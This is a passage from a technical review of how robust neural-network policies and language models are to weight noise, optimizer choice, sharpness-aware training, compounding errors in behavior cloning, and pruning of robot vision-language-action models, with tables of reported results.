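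Extra capacity wouldn't help this network either. If the hidden layer between W₁ and W₂ has h neurons instead of d, with the same inputs and outputs, the threshold is still 2dγ². But the product of the noise in the two layers adds d²hγ⁴ to the loss. In the example, widening the hidden layer from 100 to 1,000 neurons raises that term from 6.25 to 62.5. Relative noise would not have this effect, because idle neurons' zero weights would stay at zero.

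### The margin-to-spread ratio

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, related tolerance of weight noise to a property of a model's outputs. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and its first choice is the token with the highest score. If s is the score of the correct token, the margin-to-spread ratio is

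ρ = (s − mean score of the wrong tokens) / (standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores)

Suppose the correct token scores 10, and the wrong tokens average 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The margin is the correct token's distance from that average, not from the runner-up, so it is 8, and the ratio of margin to standard deviation is 4. Doubling every score leaves the ratio at 4, so a model can't raise it just by scaling up its outputs.

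If independent noise with standard deviation τ disturbs every score, and κ is the standard deviation of the wrong scores, the expected share of wrong tokens that stay below the correct one is at least

ρ² / (ρ² + 1 + 2τ²/κ²)

In the example, noise as large as the spread leaves at least 84% of the wrong tokens ranked below the correct one. This is a weak guarantee for the first choice, which changes if even one wrong token overtakes the correct one.

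Li, Gai and colleagues analyze a simple memory, a d × d matrix of weights that has to link each of N random keys to its own random value. They find that after one step of gradient descent from zero, with many more facts than dimensions, the margin-to-spread ratio is roughly √(d²/N). This is the square root of the number of weights per fact, so storing four times as many facts in the same matrix halves the ratio. In simulations with 10,000 training steps, the ratio also fell as the number of facts per dimension grew. This supports using data per parameter as a gauge of slack, at least for unrelated facts that can't share weights.

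Li, Gai and colleagues then measured the margin-to-spread ratio in 72 pretrained language models with 30 to 600 million parameters, taking the median over the tokens each model predicted correctly. They added noise to each weight matrix, scaled the noise to a fraction of the matrix's length, and found the fraction at which the loss rose by 0.05. Models with a higher ratio tended to tolerate more noise, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation was the same for a loss increase of 0.1.

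Because the noise scaled with the weights in each matrix, larger weights alone did not make a model look more tolerant. But the 72 models differed in size, amount of data and optimizer, so the correlation can't show which of these produced the tolerance.

### Why the crossover comes earlier in larger models

The 72 models came from a comparison of two optimizers. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, scales the step for each weight separately. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, with a step of equal size in all of the matrix's independent directions. Li, Gai and colleagues completed nearly 600 pretraining runs, with 5 to 2,560 tokens per parameter, and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on four datasets. For each pretrained model, they varied the fine-tuning settings and recorded the loss on the new data and the pretraining data.

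Muon reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every model size and data budget. It also gave better tradeoffs between learning the new task and keeping the old one when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW did better once there was enough. The next table gives the lowest tested ratio of tokens to parameters at which AdamW was ahead.

| Parameters | StackMathQA (math) | GSM8K (school math) | Alpaca (instructions) | MusicPile (music) |
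|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 320 | 80 | 160 | 640 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 300 million | 20 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 600 million | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 |

Li, Gai and colleagues suggest that the crossover fell because the larger Muon models started with a smaller lead and lost it faster. At a fixed ratio of 40, Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrank as the models grew. Muon's models also forgot more, relative to AdamW's, when both had learned the new task equally well.

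Multiplying each ratio by the model's size gives the total data at the crossover. On StackMathQA, this was 9.6 billion tokens for the smallest model and 6 billion for the largest. If the reversal depended only on data per parameter, a model 20 times as large would have needed 20 times as many tokens. Across all four datasets, the totals ranged from 2.4 to 19 billion tokens, and they rose clearly with model size only on Alpaca, by a factor of 2.5. The exact crossovers are uncertain because neighboring budgets differed by a factor of two. Still, total data seems to predict the reversal better than the token-parameter ratio.

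Larger models are therefore not guaranteed to be more stable. At 10 tokens per parameter on StackMathQA, using Muon instead of AdamW was already a disadvantage for the largest model but still an advantage for the smallest. This doesn't show that large models forget more than small ones, because models trained with AdamW may have gained more stability from size than those trained with Muon.

AdamW's models tolerated more noise than Muon's in all 36 combinations of size and data budget, typically 1.4 times as much. Muon's noisy models could still have the lower loss at small budgets because they started from a lower one. AdamW's models tolerated more noise even where Muon's had the higher margin-to-spread ratio, so the ratio doesn't fully explain the difference between the optimizers. It predicted tolerance better among models trained with the same optimizer, with correlations of at least 0.87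 for AdamW and 0.92 for Muon.

The theory of the reversal covers plain gradient descent but not AdamW. In the simple memory, one step of gradient descent eventually gives a margin-to-spread ratio up to 18% higher than one step of Muon. A one-step stand-in for AdamW got closer to Muon as the number of facts grew, but was still 7% behind at the largest number tested.

### Training for tolerance at a fixed size

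Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed the training method while keeping the network size and the number of tokens the same. Their main method, Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small disturbance:

minimize over θ: the largest value of L(θ + ε) with ‖ε‖ ≤ r

The training program approximates this at every step. It calculates the gradient, moves the weights a distance r (here 0.05) in the direction that raises the loss, and calculates a second gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training. SAM prepares the network for weight changes chosen to raise the loss, rather than for random changes as training with noise does.

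Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens, using either SAM or standard AdamW. They then took the 60-million-parameter models pretrained on the most data, 3,200 tokens per parameter, and fine-tuned them on computer code. When both models had learned the code equally well, the loss on the pretraining data had risen by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model, an 80% reduction in forgetting.

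SAM also made the models more tolerant of weight changes unrelated to any new task. The loss rose less in SAM models than in standard ones when random noise of the same size was added to the weights, and similarly when the weights were rounded to 4 bits. The advantage was largest among models trained on the most tokens, which were the most fragile under standard training.

SAM models forgot less even when Watts and colleagues compared 60-million-parameter models with equal pretraining loss. This comparison tested whether SAM helped only by slowing down training, which was possible because SAM models often had a slightly higher pretraining loss and a less-trained model should be less sensitive. SAM models also forgot less when both methods used the same amount of data, but neither comparison matched both data and loss.

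SAM also worked when used only late in training. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the original recipe. The two versions had nearly equal average test scores, 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without. The SAM version lost 31% less of its earlier performance after further training on MetaMath math problems, and 40% less after 4-bit rounding. SAM did not reduce forgetting after training on music data.

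Learning-rate choices can have similar effects. Watts and colleagues found less forgetting when the peak learning rate was higher and when the rate was lowered over a shorter period at the end. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the rate high until the end of pretraining in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. These models had a worse pretraining loss than models trained with a falling rate, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher than the best of the falling-rate models.

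SAM appears to work by making the loss less curved in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights. Watts and colleagues measured lower curvature in that direction in SAM models. Curvature predicts the effects of large weight changes less reliably. Watts and colleagues usually observed less forgetting than curvature predicted, whereas Springer and colleagues found that large changes raised the loss by substantially more than predicted.

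### Separating capacity from training method

In Watts and colleagues' code experiment, one network forgot about five times as much as another with the same number of parameters and training tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters therefore can't predict a model's stability unless the training method is also known. Slack may still matter, as it does in the simple memory, and SAM may work partly by changing how a network uses its slack. But Springer and colleagues reduced slack by training for longer, which also improved the fit, and Li, Gai and colleagues focused on differences between optimizers. Isolating the effect of capacity would require comparing models of several sizes with the same data, optimizer and fit, using noise scaled to be comparable across sizes.

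These noise experiments measured loss, so such a test would also need to measure behavior. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes a change of 0.00001 to a model's weights partway through pretraining. After 200 more training steps, the loss was close to that of an unchanged copy, but 35.7% of the model's first-choice tokens differed. Sensitivity was concentrated in particular periods of training, so the result of comparing two checkpoints may depend on when the developer saved them.

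Small cloned policies can fall far outside the range of these experiments. Pomerleau's first driving network had 1,200 training scenes for about 36,600 weights, or 0.03 examples per weight, while the lowest ratio in Li, Gai and colleagues' runs was 5 tokens per parameter. Behavior cloning also often repeats the same demonstrations many times, so a policy can train longer without new data. In Springer and colleagues' two-layer network, training longer on the same task was enough to increase sensitivity. A cloned policy might likewise become more fragile with each pass through its demonstrations, even though its number of distinct examples per parameter stays the same.

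## How small weight changes become large behavior changes in a feedback loop

The noise experiments on language models scored each prediction separately. In a rollout, each action affects the states that follow, so a weight change that barely alters the action in any one state can lead to very different behavior.

### From one action to the next

Suppose noise on the weights makes an action wrong by 0.001, and this moves the next state by 0.001. The changed state makes the policy's next action slightly different too. The environment carries the first deviation forward and adds the effect of the second. If every step multiplies the deviation by g, it reaches 0.001 · gᵗ after t steps. With growth of 5% a step (g = 1.05), it reaches about 0.13 after 100 steps.

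The dynamics are stable if g is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. Because the weight changes persist, a perturbed policy usually makes a new error at every step. The last column of the table assumes that these errors are all in the same direction.

| Growth factor g | One error of 0.001, after 100 steps | A new error of 0.001 at each of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.000006 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
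| 1.05 | 0.13 | 2.6 |

A weight change can also alter g itself. Suppose a robot's distance from the center of a path grows by 5% each step unless it steers. The policy steers back by the distance times a weight of 0.06, so g is 0.99 and the robot slowly returns to the center. If noise lowers the weight to 0.04, g becomes 1.01. Over 1,000 steps, a starting distance of 1 centimeter would grow to about 200 meters, although the robot would leave the path long before that.

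This change barely increases the cloning loss. In the demonstrations, the robot is never more than 1 centimeter from the center, so the new weight moves the steering by at most 0.02 centimeters. Raising the weight to 0.08 would increase the loss by exactly the same amount but bring the robot back to the center faster. Block and colleagues proved that, in linear systems generally, a small change to the policy can reduce reward by an amount that grows exponentially with the length of the rollout, while other changes of similar size don't reduce it at all.

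In a feedback loop, a modest effect of spare capacity can decide whether the policy succeeds or fails. In the path example, the weight can fall by only 0.01 before the robot stops returning to the center. If the policy splits the weight into 100 equal copies, absolute noise of 0.001 on each copy gives a typical total error of 0.01, enough to reach that limit, compared with 0.001 for a single weight. With relative noise of 20%, the single weight has the larger typical error, 0.012 compared with 0.0012 for the 100 copies.

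### When errors stay small

Block and colleagues also proved that errors stay small in linear systems if the expert keeps the system from diverging and the clone is close enough to the expert. They trained a linear policy and a small network with 32 hidden neurons to clone an expert controlling a simple two-dimensional system, and the reward did not oscillate during training for either one. In a second system, a simulated spring, they ended the rollout with an infinite penalty if the position passed a certain point. The reward then oscillated even for a linear policy with only a few weights, so fragile behavior doesn't require a large network.

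Stable dynamics do not always prevent errors from compounding. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic clone can make exponentially larger errors in a rollout than on the demonstrations, even when the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

The proof uses two environments that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose actions would destabilize the other environment. Taking no action would be safe in both but would copy neither expert. A smooth, deterministic policy that copies the demonstrations well must therefore destabilize one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, random actions and no action were worse than the learned policies at first, but better by the end.

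Policies can avoid this result by action chunking, carrying out several planned actions before responding to the state again, so that the loop has fewer chances to amplify an error. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also limit compounding, even with ordinary behavior cloning. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies. However, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the dynamics themselves may be unstable, no method that learns only from expert demonstrations can rule out exponential compounding.

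Cao and Xie give conditions under which errors grow only polynomially with the length of the rollout. The first condition is a form of stability: the effect of an action error shrinks by a constant factor at every step. This limits how far two rollouts can drift apart for given differences between their actions. However, the policy can keep creating new action differences as it responds to the changed states.

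The second condition limits those new differences by requiring the policy to give nearly the same probabilities to the same actions in nearby states. Two rollouts that share random draws will then usually take exactly the same action, so the action adds nothing to the gap between them. A smooth deterministic policy can fail this condition because its action changes a little whenever the state does. Cao and Xie apply the theory to rounded actions. It would cover changed weights only if the perturbed policy also met these conditions.

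### Cloned walkers of different sizes

Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020) found in *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* that a cloned policy's average reward in the game depended on when they stopped training it. Choosing the right moment raised the reward from 9.5 to 13.1. They had expected the policy to improve steadily during training, and suspected that uneven sampling of the demonstrations was part of the reason it didn't.

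Block and colleagues came closest to testing how spare capacity affects the stability of a cloned policy. Their main task was controlling Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. They trained the expert, a 2-layer network 128 neurons wide, by reinforcement learning, then recorded 1,000 of its rollouts and trained clones on 900 of them. The clones were either fully connected networks (MLPs) or Transformers, with 2, 4 or 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. All of them were large enough to represent the expert.

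Block and colleagues moved a clone's weights in two directions taken from its training steps and tested a grid of about 40,000 neighboring policies from the same 20 starting positions. The Lipschitz constant, the most a quantity can change per unit of distance moved, was about 50 for the cloning loss and at least 20,000 for the reward. With the expert's reward scaled to 1, a weight change of length 0.00001 could move the reward by 0.2 but the loss by only about 0.0005. The reward was also jagged when the weights moved in random directions.

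They then measured how much each clone's reward varied during the middle half of training. The next table gives the difference between the highest and lowest average reward in that period, as a share of the expert's reward. Each figure is the median of three training runs.

| Clone | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-layer MLP | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
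| 4-layer MLP | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 6-layer MLP | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 2-layer Transformer | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 4-layer Transformer | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 6-layer Transformer | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Swings in reward shrank steadily as width increased in the 2-layer MLPs, but not in the 6-layer MLPs or the Transformers. Block and colleagues concluded that changing the scale or architecture does not eliminate the instability. The table supports this conclusion, since no size removed the swings, but it also suggests that width may help in shallow networks.

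Some of the apparent benefit of width comes from faster learning. The 2-layer clone with a width of 128 first came within 5% of its best reward about two-thirds of the way through training, while the one with a width of 1,024 got there after 6% of training. The narrow clone's swing of 0.61 therefore includes ordinary improvement as well as instability. It ended training with only 66% of the expert's reward. It was large enough to represent the expert, but it had no spare capacity by the definition used here because it did not learn the expert's behavior.

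Wider clones also fit the expert better. In the 2-layer MLPs, the final loss fell from 0.075 to 0.021 as the width grew, so the effect of width can't be separated from that of fit. But a better fit was not enough to steady the deeper networks. In the 6-layer MLPs, the loss fell from 0.051 to 0.015, while the swing fell only from 0.55 to 0.49. The 6-layer Transformer with a width of 1,024 had a loss of 0.013 and a swing of 0.57.

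A network's depth may affect its stability more than how well it fits the training data. A 2-layer and a 4-layer MLP both finished with a loss of 0.021, but their rewards swung by 0.17 and 0.32. Block and colleagues also found shallower models less susceptible to the problem. Each network had only three runs, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance.

The noise came from the optimizer, so its size was not controlled across widths. AdamW can move a wider network farther at each step, so the wide 2-layer clones may have been steadier despite larger disturbances. A more direct test would add noise of a known size to the finished policies. All the clones but the smallest would be suitable, because they ended training with at least 97% of the expert's reward.

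The swings also depended on the task. The 4-layer MLP with a width of 1,024 had a swing of 0.19 on Walker2d, 0.37 on the one-legged Hopper, 0.15 on the four-legged Ant and 0.03 on Humanoid, so more complex bodies were not always harder to control steadily. The table of widths and depths covers only Walker2d.

### Less data and stronger weight decay

Block and colleagues also trained the 4-layer MLP on different numbers of demonstrations. Its swings grew from 0.19 with 900 rollouts to 0.26 with 500 and 0.52 with 200. This is the opposite of what we would expect if training on more data per parameter made a policy fragile by using up its spare capacity. However, the smaller datasets also gave a worse fit to new demonstrations, which may have outweighed any benefit of extra capacity. More data did not always reduce the swings, since the same network swung by 0.53 with an unlimited supply of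 fresh demonstrations.

Stronger weight decay made the clones less steady and worsened their fit. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.3 increased the swing from 0.17 to 0.55 in the 4-layer MLP and from 0.17 to 0.73 in the matching Transformer. Ito and colleagues found that strong weight decay made wide classifiers easier to average, so a setting that helps against one kind of weight change may not help against another. Weight decay shrinks the weights, but AdamW's steps stay about the same size, so each step may have become larger relative to the weights.

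### Averaging weights over training

The most effective remedy was to average the weights over the course of training. The training program keeps a second set of weights θ̃ and updates it after every step:

θ̃ ← (1 − γ)θ̃ + γθ

Here θ is the current set of weights and γ is a small number, which fell to as little as 0.0001 during training. This exponential moving average produces a separate policy that changes more slowly, without affecting training.

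Averaging reduced the swings in all 24 networks in the table. With averaging, the swings were at most 0.13 in every network except the three MLPs with a width of 128, where they were 0.52, 0.60 and 0.24. Most of the swing in the smallest clone remained, which fits the explanation that much of it came from slow learning. But the average had to be updated often. When Block and colleagues updated it only every 50 steps, the averaged 4-layer MLP never learned to walk well.

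Averaging checkpoints removes noise that training has left in the weights. Suppose a walking policy works only while one weight stays within 0.01 of its ideal value. If training noise typically pushes the weight 0.02 away in either direction, the walker will fall over with most checkpoints. The weight's average over many checkpoints will be much closer to the ideal value. An averaged policy may also tolerate new noise better, because its weight has more room to move in either direction.

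Averaging weights also made the output of language models more stable. Block and colleagues trained a model with 270 million parameters on short children's stories and compared versions that were one training step apart. Each version continued the same openings, always choosing the most likely next token. At three stages of training, neighboring versions wrote different continuations for 89%, 77% and 53% of the openings. With averaged weights, the figures were 5%, 2% and 1%. A single changed word counted as a difference, so these figures don't measure how much the stories diverged, but in one example a boy and his dog shared a ball in some versions and fought over it in others.

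### Cliffs in the return landscape

Policies that learn from reward show similar instability. The return landscape describes how a policy's return varies with its weights. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) uses chaos theory to show that this landscape can be fractal, or jagged at every scale. The analysis uses the Lyapunov exponent, which is the long-run average of the logarithm of g. Where the landscape is fractal, the return has no well-defined slope or curvature, so the formulas for flatness can describe the cloning loss but not the return.

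In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tested how single training updates affect the return of 600 policies for a simulated four-legged robot, trained with three reinforcement learning methods. Starting from each policy, they made 1,000 separate updates and ran a rollout after each one. Policies with the same average return differed widely in how much a single update could change it. For some, up to about 10% of updates cut the return to less than half its usual value.

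Most of these failures were sudden. Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing policies, each one update away from the same original policy. The two usually earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing one stumbled. A growing deviation may have little effect on reward until it makes the robot lose its balance, so short rollouts can miss a failure that appears in longer ones.

Rahn and colleagues also tested policies along the straight line between two sets of weights. The return often collapsed along the line between policies from different training runs, but almost never between policies from the same run, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. The result may explain why averaging weights within a run works so well. It also means that fragile and steady policies can lie in the same connected region of weight space.

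Training can steer policies toward the steadier parts of that region. Rahn and colleagues rejected updates that made the worst outcomes of the next update worse. After only 40 training steps with this method, fragile policies were less likely to fail. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) instead changed the training signal to discourage extreme outcomes. The table shows the standard deviation of the return after one update, for ordinary PPO and for whichever of their two methods did better overall.

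| Task | PPO | Modified training |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 196 |

The method cut the spread by about 75% on Hopper and Walker2D, with similar returns, but increased it on HalfCheetah. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) describes another way to smooth the landscape, by adding randomness to the policy's actions during training. The randomness can also hide a good policy if only a very small region of weights around it works.

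None of these studies isolates the effect of policy size. Comparing one small policy with one large one could easily mislead, because the same training method can produce both steady and fragile policies.

### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model also works in a feedback loop, because each action changes what it reads next. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters to shop on a simulated website (WebShop) and do household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld). They then altered the models and measured how often the altered models completed their tasks. A channel here is one of the internal signals in the model's feed-forward layers.

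| Change to the model | WebShop success | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 87.6% |
| Random scaling of every channel, typically by 20% | 18.7% | 65.0% |
| Random removal of 5% of channels | 12.2% | 54.6% |
| Pruning of the 20% of channels rated least important | 2.3% | 41.7% |
| Rounding of weights to 6 bits | 45.2% | 87.0% |

Scaling a channel has the same effect as multiplying all the weights applied to it by one factor. The noise is therefore proportional to each weight's size, but all the weights applied to the same channel share it, so it can't average out among them.

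Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to long tasks, in which one wrong action can disrupt every later step. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because the ALFWorld agent was more robust than the WebShop agent even though ALFWorld allows up to 50 steps and WebShop only 15. The ALFWorld agent also succeeded more often before the weight changes, so its correct actions may have had wider margins over the alternatives. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on other models as evidence that single-answer tasks suffer less, which makes the effect of the feedback loop hard to isolate. They also tested only one model size.

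Wang and colleagues found that training with noise made the agents more robust only when they adjusted the noise to each channel's sensitivity. Their method adds less noise to channels that strongly affect the training objective. Compared with noise-free training, it raised WebShop success from 18.7% to 30.1% in tests with random scaling, and from 57.0% to 60.0% in tests without noise. Training with equal noise on every channel lowered these rates to 17.9% and 50.6%.

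## Pruning cloned policies

Pruning, or removing weights from a trained policy, is the most direct test of spare capacity. If a policy still works without half its weights, it apparently had more than it needed. A failure is harder to interpret, because the policy might quickly learn to work without those weights if it were retrained. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the experimenters retrain the policy after pruning.

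### Ways to prune a policy

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or attention heads (the parts of a Transformer that combine information from different positions), which leaves a narrower network. Depth pruning removes whole layers.

The simplest rule for choosing weights is to remove the smallest, and the flatness formula shows when this works. Removing weight i changes it by −θᵢ, so at a minimum of the loss, removing that weight alone raises the loss by about

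½ · Hᵢᵢ · θᵢ²

where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature for that weight. Removing the smallest weights does the least harm only if the curvature is similar for all of them. Magnitude also depends on how training happens to scale the network. Rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the behavior unchanged but can put either set first in line for removal.

Other rules directly estimate how much pruning would change the loss. A Taylor score multiplies each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, takes the absolute value, and adds up the results over sample inputs and over all the weights in a neuron or head. The neurons or heads with the lowest scores are removed first.

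Most recent pruning experiments on cloned policies use vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build a VLA by training a pretrained image-and-text model on robot demonstrations. In *RLRC*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) pruned OpenVLA, a 7.5-billion-parameter VLA, and tested it on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table shows its success on one group of tasks after each of four methods was used separately to prune the model's language part by 20%.

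| Pruning method | What it removes | Success with no repair | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.7% | – |
| Magnitude | individual weights | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| Wanda (weights and the signals they receive) | individual weights | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| LLM-Pruner (Taylor score) | whole units | 23.4% | 84.0% |
| FLAP | whole units | 0.2% | 82.6% |

One form of pruning barely harmed the policy, while another form at the same ratio ruined it, so how much of a policy can be removed depends on how it is pruned.

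### Three meanings of "removable"

Two policies can behave identically and have the same spare capacity, yet only one of them may tolerate pruning. In the earlier example, a policy splits a single steering weight of 1 into 100 copies of 0.01, so 99 weights are spare. Removing 50 copies halves the steering until retraining doubles the remaining weights. If one weight were 1 and the other 99 were zero, removing those 99 would change nothing.

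Three quantities therefore need to be kept apart:

- The share of weights that can go with no repair measures how well the present network withstands this disturbance.
- The share that can go with retraining shows whether the remaining network can still learn the behavior, with the help of the weights or connections it has inherited.
- The smallest network that can learn the behavior from the start determines the spare capacity, p − m.

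Researchers disagree about which of these counts as redundancy. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that if a policy needs retraining after pruning, the removed weights were probably not redundant. They chose which weights to remove by how much each group had changed when the original vision-language model became a robot policy. This way, they removed 12% to 30% of the parameters of two VLAs and kept about 90% of the original performance with no repair. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Drop-Then-Recovery*, count layers as unnecessary for a task if the policy recovers its success after fine-tuning. The two positions are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measure the stability of a finished policy, while Sun and colleagues come closer to measuring its spare capacity.

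A pruned policy's success rate before retraining can be a poor guide to its success rate afterward. *AutoPruner* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) compared two policies made by removing different sets of eight layers from OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA. Before retraining, one succeeded in 85.8% of episodes and the other in 13.8%. After the same retraining, they reached 91.6% and 92.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

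### How much repair restores

Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation*, removed attention heads and neurons from the 6.74-billion-parameter language backbones of OpenVLA-OFT and another VLA, CogACT. They repaired the pruned policies either by fine-tuning on demonstrations alone or by adding distillation, which also trains the pruned policy to match the original's internal signals. They measured success with and without repair at nine levels of pruning, testing OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Long, whose tasks have many steps, and CogACT on a different simulator.

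| Backbone parameters removed | OpenVLA-OFT, no repair | Fine-tuning | With distillation | CogACT, no repair | Fine-tuning | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | – | – | 67.2% | – | – |
| 27% | 89.2% | 90.2% | 91.9% | 67.8% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| 45% | 54.4% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 61.5% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| 63% | 0.8% | 87.6% | 89.7% | 43.9% | 61.6% | 71.9% |
| 72% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 90.1% | 21.4% | 46.5% | 68.6% |
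| 81% | – | 84.1% | 88.6% | 5.7% | 36.6% | 56.2% |
| 89% | – | 76.7% | 74.7% | 1.6% | 31.9% | 45.8% |

Removing 63% of the backbone cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 93.2% to 0.8%. Fine-tuning restored it to 87.6%, and distillation restored it to 89.7%. The original policy therefore needed the removed parameters to work, although a retrained policy could do without most of them.

Scores after fine-tuning don't show how much the policies retained after pruning, because fine-tuning also trains them further on the task. CogACT scored 75.8% after mild pruning and fine-tuning, compared with 67.2% for the original, and this improvement is also a change from the original's behavior.

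Reinforcement learning can restore more success than fine-tuning, but it takes more compute. Chen and colleagues pruned OpenVLA-OFT at a nominal ratio of 90%, which lowered its success on LIBERO-Long from 94.5% to zero. Fine-tuning brought it back to 86.8%, and reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task raised it to 94.8%. Their whole procedure took about 320 hours of GPU time, compared with about 8 for distillation. Any behavior that completes the task earns the reward, so the policy may recover its success without recovering its original actions. Chen and colleagues limited this by adding a cloning loss, which they reduced during training.

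A third kind of repair needs no training. In *Don't Run with Scissors*, Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculated the difference between each layer's original and pruned weights, kept the main patterns in that difference, and added them back as a compact correction. With half the weights in OpenVLA's language backbone removed, the correction raised success from 31.8% to 60.2%, and with 70% removed, from 1.2% to 24.6%. But the correction restores some of the capacity that pruning took away. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, storing the 500 patterns they kept takes about a quarter as many numbers as the original weights.

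Pruning can make a policy dangerous as well as ineffective. When Jabbour and colleagues pruned all of OpenVLA by half, its success rate fell from 85.2% to zero, and the share of episodes with a safety violation rose from 33.4% to as much as 51.6%. A pruned humanoid robot failed all ten attempts to put an apple in a bin and behaved unsafely in nine of them, for example by hitting the table or its own body.

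A vision-language model of similar size withstood pruning much better. Removing half the weights in its language backbone lowered its score on a document-reading test from 93.9 to 88.2. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that VLAs are more fragile because their weight matrices spread information over more independent patterns, so even small weights carry some of it. The feedback loop could also explain the difference, since a reading error doesn't change the next document. The experiment compared different models on different tests, so it can't separate the two explanations.

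### Spare capacity in one part of a policy

A policy can have much spare capacity in one component and very little in another. Sun and colleagues removed every second layer from one component of a VLA at a time, then fine-tuned what was left. The full OpenVLA-OFT model scored 95.0% on LIBERO. After the same amount of fine-tuning, it scored 98.3% with half its language layers and 95.1% with two of them. Removing half the vision layers cut only 3.6% of the model's parameters but lowered success to 83.9%.

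Removing layers from the action component can reduce success the most. In another VLA, π0.5, success fell from 91.7% to 91.0% with only two language layers left, to 62.4% with only two vision layers left, and to 26.2% with only two action layers left. A total parameter count would not show this difference between components.

The higher score with half the language layers doesn't necessarily mean the extra layers did harm. Chen and colleagues list an average of 97.1% for the full OpenVLA-OFT, so Sun and colleagues may have trained their full model too briefly. They also point out that LIBERO's instructions are short and follow templates, so the test requires little language understanding.

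Even within LIBERO, spare capacity varies by task. Lin and colleagues used a language-model agent to search for layers to remove from OpenVLA-OFT. On the tasks that vary the object, a policy that kept 4 of its 32 layers reached a 92.6% success rate after retraining, compared with 98.2% for the original. On the other three groups of tasks, the selected policies kept 24 layers.

### Equal scores on familiar tasks

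Retraining can restore a pruned policy's success on familiar tasks but may leave it weaker elsewhere. In *SPAR*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) pruned the language part of π0.5 and fine-tuned the smaller policies on demonstrations. One policy with about 40% fewer parameters had a success rate of 96.7% on LIBERO, compared with 96.8% for the original. On a real two-armed robot, it succeeded in 76 of 120 trials and the original in 85, a difference that could be due to chance.

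Heavier pruning was more clearly harmful. Zheng and colleagues also used LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, instructions, starting position and other conditions. The table shows success after fine-tuning and after further training with reinforcement learning (RL).

| Parameters | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO, after RL | LIBERO-Plus, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.37 billion (original) | 96.8% | 84.0% | 97.7% | 84.5% |
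| 1.78 billion | 95.9% | 72.7% | 97.8% | 78.2% |
| 1.44 billion | 92.3% | 59.4% | 96.5% | 66.3% |
| 1.12 billion | 84.6% | 47.5% | 93.5% | 56.8% |

Before reinforcement learning, the smallest policy was 12 points behind the original on the standard tasks and 37 points behind under changed conditions. It did especially badly when the instructions changed, succeeding 31% of the time compared with 86% for the original. After reinforcement learning, the 1.78-billion-parameter policy matched the original on the standard tasks but was still 6 points behind under changed conditions. Weights that look spare on the training tasks may therefore still be needed when conditions change.

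The choice of weights to remove can also matter after it stops affecting the standard score. Kim and colleagues used three rules to make separate pruned versions of OpenVLA-OFT, each with 45% of the backbone removed, then repaired each policy with distillation.

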